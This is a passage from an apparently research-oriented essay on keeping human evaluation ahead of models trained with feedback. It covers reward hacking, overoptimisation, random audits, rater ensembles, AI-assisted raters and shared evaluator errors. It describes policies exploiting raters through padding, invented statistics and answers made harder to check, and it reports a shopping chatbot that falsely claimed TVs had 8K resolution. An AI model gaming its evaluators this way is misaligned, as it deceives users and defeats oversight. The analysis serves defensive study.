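### Did the voters change?

In the Llama 4 episode, as in the GPT-4o one, the countermoves came from the people who use the ratings, not from the raters. Voters ranked the experimental version of Maverick second, and the site's operators and users of the public version raised the alarm.

Voters may still have been changing more slowly. The operators could test this by estimating the style correction's coefficient $\gamma$, which measures how strongly voters favour longer answers, separately for each month. A steady fall would suggest that voters were growing tired of padding, and a rise would suggest that they were getting used to it. The same method would work for emoji and tone. Outsiders could try it too, because LMSYS published votes together with the style features of the answers.

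The results would have to be interpreted carefully, because the visitors and their questions also change from month to month. Asking the same people to judge a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals would be more reliable.

### An experiment with two learners

In none of the studies above did real raters and a language-model policy adapt to each other over many rounds. Wen and colleagues used real people but gave them no chance to learn, while Williams and colleagues ran many rounds with simulated people. Real people and real policies both changed on Chatbot Arena and at OpenAI, but neither case had a comparison group or a measure of true quality.

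An experiment that filled this gap would need a task where researchers can establish the right answer without relying on the raters, such as either of Wen and colleagues' tasks. The same raters would have to take part throughout, and the reward model would have to learn from their latest ratings, so that what the raters learned could reach the policy. Raters would also need something to learn from, so after each round the researchers could tell some of them which judgements had been wrong and tell the others nothing, as is common in real rating work.

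Two comparison groups would separate the two kinds of learning. In one, the policy would stay fixed while the raters received feedback, so any change in accuracy would come from the raters. In the other, the policy would keep training but new raters would judge it in every round, so any change would come from the policy. The experiment would then have four conditions, including the two in which both sides learn, one with feedback for the raters and one without.

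The researchers could also vary the amount of training between rounds, as Chasnov and colleagues varied the machine's speed in the cursor game. They would need to count each type of exploit separately. A steady overall error rate could mean that the raters and the policy had settled, but it could also hide a cycle in which raters learn to reject invented statistics, the policy switches to selective quotation, and the statistics return once raters stop checking them.

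Such an experiment would take more than 1,500 hours of human judging, about ten times as much as Wen and colleagues' human study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the share of wrong answers that raters accept, starting from about half, researchers would need around 390 wrong answers per condition in each round. They would also need about as many right answers, so that raters can't do well by rejecting everything. At three minutes per answer, these 780 judgements would take 39 hours, and four conditions over ten rounds would take 1,560 hours. The full experiment would need somewhat more time because judgements by the same person are not independent.

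For a large developer, though, the about 31,000 judgements the experiment would require are a small amount of data. Meta collected more than twice as many in an average week for Llama 2.

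## How can a slower evaluator keep up?

An evaluator who reacts slowly can still limit how far the policy moves between corrections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out where that limit should be. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective a machine optimises. Because resources are limited, the machine can eventually improve the included attributes only by taking resources from the others.

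If the objective never changes, the machine will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some unlisted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or unwelcome. That tends to be true when each further improvement in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources.

### How far the policy may move between revisions

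Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content, and a simplified version shows how revising the objective helps. Suppose the site's owner cares equally about advertising revenue $A$ and the well-being of users $B$, so utility is $A + B$. Limited resources keep $A^2 + B^2$ at or below 100. The site starts at $A = 6$ and $B = 8$, where utility is 14, and the machine maximises revenue alone. Utility first rises to 14.14, where $A$ and $B$ are equal. It then falls to 14 when $A$ reaches 8, and to 10 when $A$ reaches 10 and $B$ is 0.

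The owner therefore gains by stepping in before $A$ passes 8, which is 2.83 units from the start in a straight line. If the machine moves the site by at most 0.5 units a day, the owner can safely wait five days between revisions. After a week, the machine may have moved the site 3.5 units, which would lower utility to 13.8. With a machine ten times as fast, the owner would have to step in every 12 hours.

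In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the machine's top speed, $\delta$ the time between revisions and $r$ the distance within which any improvement in the objective is also a real improvement. The person is sure to gain as long as

$$\varepsilon\delta < r.$$

At each revision, the person also has to list the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use.

The safe distance shrinks as the situation improves. At $A = 7$ and $B = 7.14$, $r$ is only 0.2. The owner would have to step in about every ten hours and could gain less than 0.001 in total by continuing. A slow evaluator is better off stopping the machine at that point.

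The guarantee also depends on the machine being efficient, never sacrificing more of an unlisted attribute than it needs to. A wasteful machine could ruin users' well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Feedback training doesn't enforce efficiency. The person in the model also sees every attribute at each revision, including the unlisted ones. Raters who don't notice a decline in some quality have no reason to add it to their criteria.

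### Qualities that the evaluation misses

Wang and Huang prove that the policy puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. This result seems less hopeful, but it assumes that the evaluation misses the same qualities every time.

Suppose instead that the evaluator checks quality $i$ at random, with probability $c_i$. The weight that the policy gives this quality becomes

$$\lambda c_i r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i.$$

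If the evaluator sets each $c_i r_i$ in proportion to the quality's true importance $w_i$, the policy divides its effort ideally. In the earlier example of two equally important qualities, the policy put 80% of its effort into the one that the evaluator always checked. If the evaluator instead tosses a coin to choose which one to check, both get a weight of 3/4 and the policy splits its effort equally, even though the evaluator still checks only one per answer. The result therefore holds for qualities that the evaluator can't check or hasn't thought of, but it doesn't have to hold for those that the evaluator only lacks the time to check in every answer.

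Wang and Huang also assume that the policy has a fixed amount of effort. In the example, a more capable policy with 2.5 times as much effort would make the neglected quality as good as the ideal split of the original effort would have made it. An evaluator could therefore see every quality improve while the policy still fell 5% short of what it could have achieved. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the person can end up worse off than at the start.

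When a policy uses tools, such as search engines and code interpreters, pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking. The number of qualities to check therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 qualities and twenty create at least 210. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of qualities.

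They conclude that the distortion must then keep getting worse, but this doesn't follow, because their main proposition doesn't establish that distortion rises as coverage falls. Consider the same example with many equally important qualities, where those the evaluation covers have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 1/2. The policy falls 5.1% short of the ideal when the evaluation covers half of the qualities, 5.7% when it covers a third and only 3.5% when it covers a tenth. The shortfall is smaller at a tenth because, with so little coverage, the rating hardly affects how the policy divides its effort. The shortfall does keep growing if the developer concentrates the same total reward on fewer and fewer measures, rising from 11% at half coverage to 45% at a tenth.

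Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of ability, a policy will put effort into making its answers harder to evaluate, and that developers may then get worse results from a more capable policy. They assume that effective coverage never improves as the policy becomes more capable, and their argument for a threshold is incomplete. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study did become harder to check even though the models that wrote them were small, so this doesn't seem to require great ability.

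### Repeated correction in a simulation

Wang and Huang analyse a single period and leave learning over time to future work. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of feedback training to test whether repeated correction reduces *overoptimisation*, in which the trained reward model's score rises while true quality stagnates or falls. They used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection built for such simulations. A reward model with seven billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of a human, so its score counted as true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on these preferences had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and updated the policy for 6,000 steps.

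In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the reward model's scores were much closer to true quality, and with a suitable set-up the policy could move just as far without a collapse. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. The most reliable method was to go back to the original model every time and train it against the improved reward model. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average quality score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but didn't match restarting, and it couldn't rescue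 the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting therefore removes exploits that further training may not remove. But the policy also loses what it has learned, so it can't improve by more than one round of training allows.

The simulation used a fixed model in place of the human, as Gauthier and colleagues' experiments did, so new preferences could correct the reward model's mistakes instead of confirming them. This is good evidence that repetition reduces errors in predicting the ratings, but it can't show that repetition reduces errors in the ratings themselves.

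### Fewer updates between ratings

A developer can lower $\varepsilon\delta$ in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition by training the policy less between rounds of ratings. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model damps cycles and also limits how far the policy moves. A developer could use Bai and colleagues' comparison of two separately trained reward models to decide when to stop training.

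Under the turn-taking formula, if the evaluator takes five weeks to close an exploit, slowing the policy's search from one week to four lowers the share of time with an open exploit from 83% to 56%. But useful improvements would probably arrive more slowly too, unless the developer paid for more frequent ratings.

More frequent ratings don't help if raters can't see the flaw. If the policy changes in small steps, raters may even miss a flaw that they would notice in a sudden change, such as the GPT-4o update.

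### Random audits

In the inspection game, auditing a fifth of the answers was enough because the policy lost four times as much from a caught shortcut as it gained from an uncaught one. Feedback training makes such penalties harder to impose, since a comparison usually records only which answer was preferred.

Suppose that an answer with an exploit beats an equally good answer without it in a share $p$ of ordinary comparisons, but always loses when an expert audits the comparison. If the expert audits a share $a$ of all comparisons, the exploit wins $(1-a)p$ of them. This drops below one half when

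$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

An exploit that wins 60% of ordinary comparisons no longer gives the policy an advantage when the expert audits more than 17% of them. If the exploit wins 70%, the expert has to audit 29%. The developer can reduce the share that needs auditing by giving audited comparisons more weight when training the reward model. If each counts four times, audits of just over 9% are enough in the second case. The comparisons to audit have to be chosen at random after the policy has answered, so that the policy can't behave well only when an audit is likely.

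Finding a rare exploit also takes many audits. If one answer in 200 contains it, an expert has to examine about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At half an hour per answer, that is 300 hours of work.

Even a good auditor can't guarantee that the policy learns what the auditor intended, because the auditor's verdicts reach the policy only through the reward model. If the reward model can't distinguish invented statistics from real ones, penalizing invented ones will lower the scores it gives to both. The policy may then stop using statistics altogether.

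### A record of old exploits

When an exploit disappears from the policy's answers, a reward model trained only on the latest ratings may lose its resistance to that exploit, as the simulated receivers in the Game of Presence lost their resistance to unused signals. Developers can prevent this by training on all the ratings collected so far, which was the best way of combining data in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Training on a constant-size sample from all rounds took less compute but did only slightly better than training on the latest ratings alone.

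If a developer trains each new reward model on all the ratings collected so far, the computation needed per model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 50 weekly rounds, that developer processes 1,275 batches in total, compared with 50 for one who uses only the newest batch each time.

Old ratings also preserve old mistakes. Suppose that padded answers won 70% of comparisons in each of nine equal batches, but raters have since learned to see through the padding, so it wins only 30%. After one new batch, padded answers still win 66% of all recorded comparisons. It takes nine new batches to bring this down to 50%, so keeping the old ratings makes the evaluator adapt more slowly. Wolf and colleagues' simulation couldn't show this because the standard never changed.

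The developer would have a better record if it kept the old answers and had current raters judge them again. This takes rating time, but raters would stay in practice at spotting old exploits, and the developer would learn how much the raters' standards had changed. But if raters had come to like an old exploit, their new ratings would remove the correction from the record.

### Raters with different weaknesses

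The more raters differ in what fools them, the harder it is for an answer to fool all of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much averaging helps. They had AI judges in mind, but the same mathematics applies to people's scores under the same assumptions. If $J$ raters make errors of the same typical size and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, their average score is as precise as that of

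$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than 3.3.

Afrin and Shihab then consider a policy that writes $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. When the raters' errors follow a bell curve, or something with tails that are no heavier, this score overstates the answer's true quality by at most

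$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, where $v$ is the variance of the raters' average error. This leaves out any error that affects every answer to a prompt equally, since such an error doesn't change which answer wins. If a single rater's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the limit for 100 answers is 3.0 points with one rater, 1.8 with ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and just under 1 with ten independent raters. Searching through 10,000 answers raises the limit for the ten correlated raters from 1.8 to 2.6, so averaging makes exploits harder to find without ruling them out.

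A company that collects ten ratings for every answer can rate only a tenth as many answers for the same money. It may get some of the benefit more cheaply by giving similar answers to different raters and letting the reward model learn the average. Averaging helps less if the company hires raters because they agree with its researchers, since raters who agree about what is good may also make the same mistakes.

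Averaging raters' judgments can't remove a weakness they all share, and most of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments were vulnerable to what the model had learned.

### Waiting for the outcome

Raters often have to predict whether an answer will turn out to be useful, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters an answer's consequences before they rate it. Real consequences may take a long time to appear or may be harmful, so in their method a language model simulates what happens after the user follows the advice.

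In one experiment, chatbots learned to advise customers in an online shop. Another language model played the customer and rated the advice, either immediately or after simulating the outcome. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but customers' purchases got worse and worse. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. After training with simulated outcomes, the chatbot said that no television on offer had it.

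The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for an item with a required feature and learned only after buying whether their item had it. Utility was −1 for buying an item without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For an item with the feature, utility was the lowest price among such items divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
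|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Average utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would hardly have distinguished them. The two-check game has a similar difference between an evaluator who sees only the part they checked and one who later learns what they missed.

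Shopping suits this method because the outcome is simple and easy to trace to the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. They also argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, because the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot said. This removes the reward for misleading the rater about the outcome, but the simulator can still be wrong. If it always overrates one brand, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

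Waiting for real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes but slows the evaluator down. If waiting adds four weeks to the five in the earlier example, an exploit the policy finds in one week is open 90% of the time instead of 83%. Waiting is still worthwhile for an exploit that raters would otherwise never notice.

### Help from other models

An AI assistant seems the obvious way to speed up an evaluator, because it can work about as fast as the policy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with human raters on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The AI, which had access to a search engine, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of the raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences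 and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Raters' accuracy rose to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence the AI had found, while showing them its explanations, verdicts and confidence made them rely on it too much. But as the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the assistance on its current raters.

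A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), shows why average accuracy can be misleading. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Majority votes of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The votes and the model often failed on different items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

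In one form of assistance, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another, Google's Gemini model split the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but on the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters with either kind of help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans.

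Shi and colleagues present these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for feedback training, because evaluators contribute most where the models are wrong. A policy is often closely related to the model that assists its raters, so it could learn to make the mistakes that the assistant misses, and the assistant's advice would lead raters to accept them.

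Using another company's model as the assistant only partly reduces this risk. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A person working alone therefore adds more independent information than a second model. Together, the two studies suggest giving raters evidence rather than verdicts and having them judge some answers without help. Unassisted ratings take longer, however, and may be less accurate on average.

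Developers could also collect unassisted human and AI judgements separately and then choose between them, as Jain and colleagues did. In Shi and colleagues' tests across 260 combinations of task and method, even the best rule for choosing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources on its own.

### Errors that everyone shares

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the policy, its raters and their assistants may settle on the same shortcut. Ratings would then be high and stable, so nothing would push the policy to change, and raters would see no reason to change their standards.

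Afrin and Shihab prove that raters' scores alone can't reveal an error that every rater shares. If every rater scores an answer 2 points too high, the scores are exactly the same as if the answer were really 2 points better. Adding raters or rounds doesn't change this. Finding the error requires some measure of quality from outside the group.

The outside measure will also have errors, which are easy to mistake for errors by the raters. Suppose a developer compares ratings with the verdicts of expert auditors. If the raters' shared error and the auditors' error are independent and each have a variance of 1, the difference between ratings and audits has a variance of 2, so the variance of the raters' error looks twice as large as it is. Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two outside measures. The developer could compare the same ratings with both audits and later outcomes, subtract the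 mean from each set of differences, multiply the two differences for each answer and average the products. If the errors in audits and outcomes are independent, they average out and the result is 1, the true variance of the raters' shared error.

The method is expensive because it needs answers for which the developer has all three measurements. It also fails if the audits and outcomes miss the same errors. An auditor who used the raters' AI assistant wouldn't be independent of the raters, and a user who never discovered that a statistic was invented would report a good outcome.
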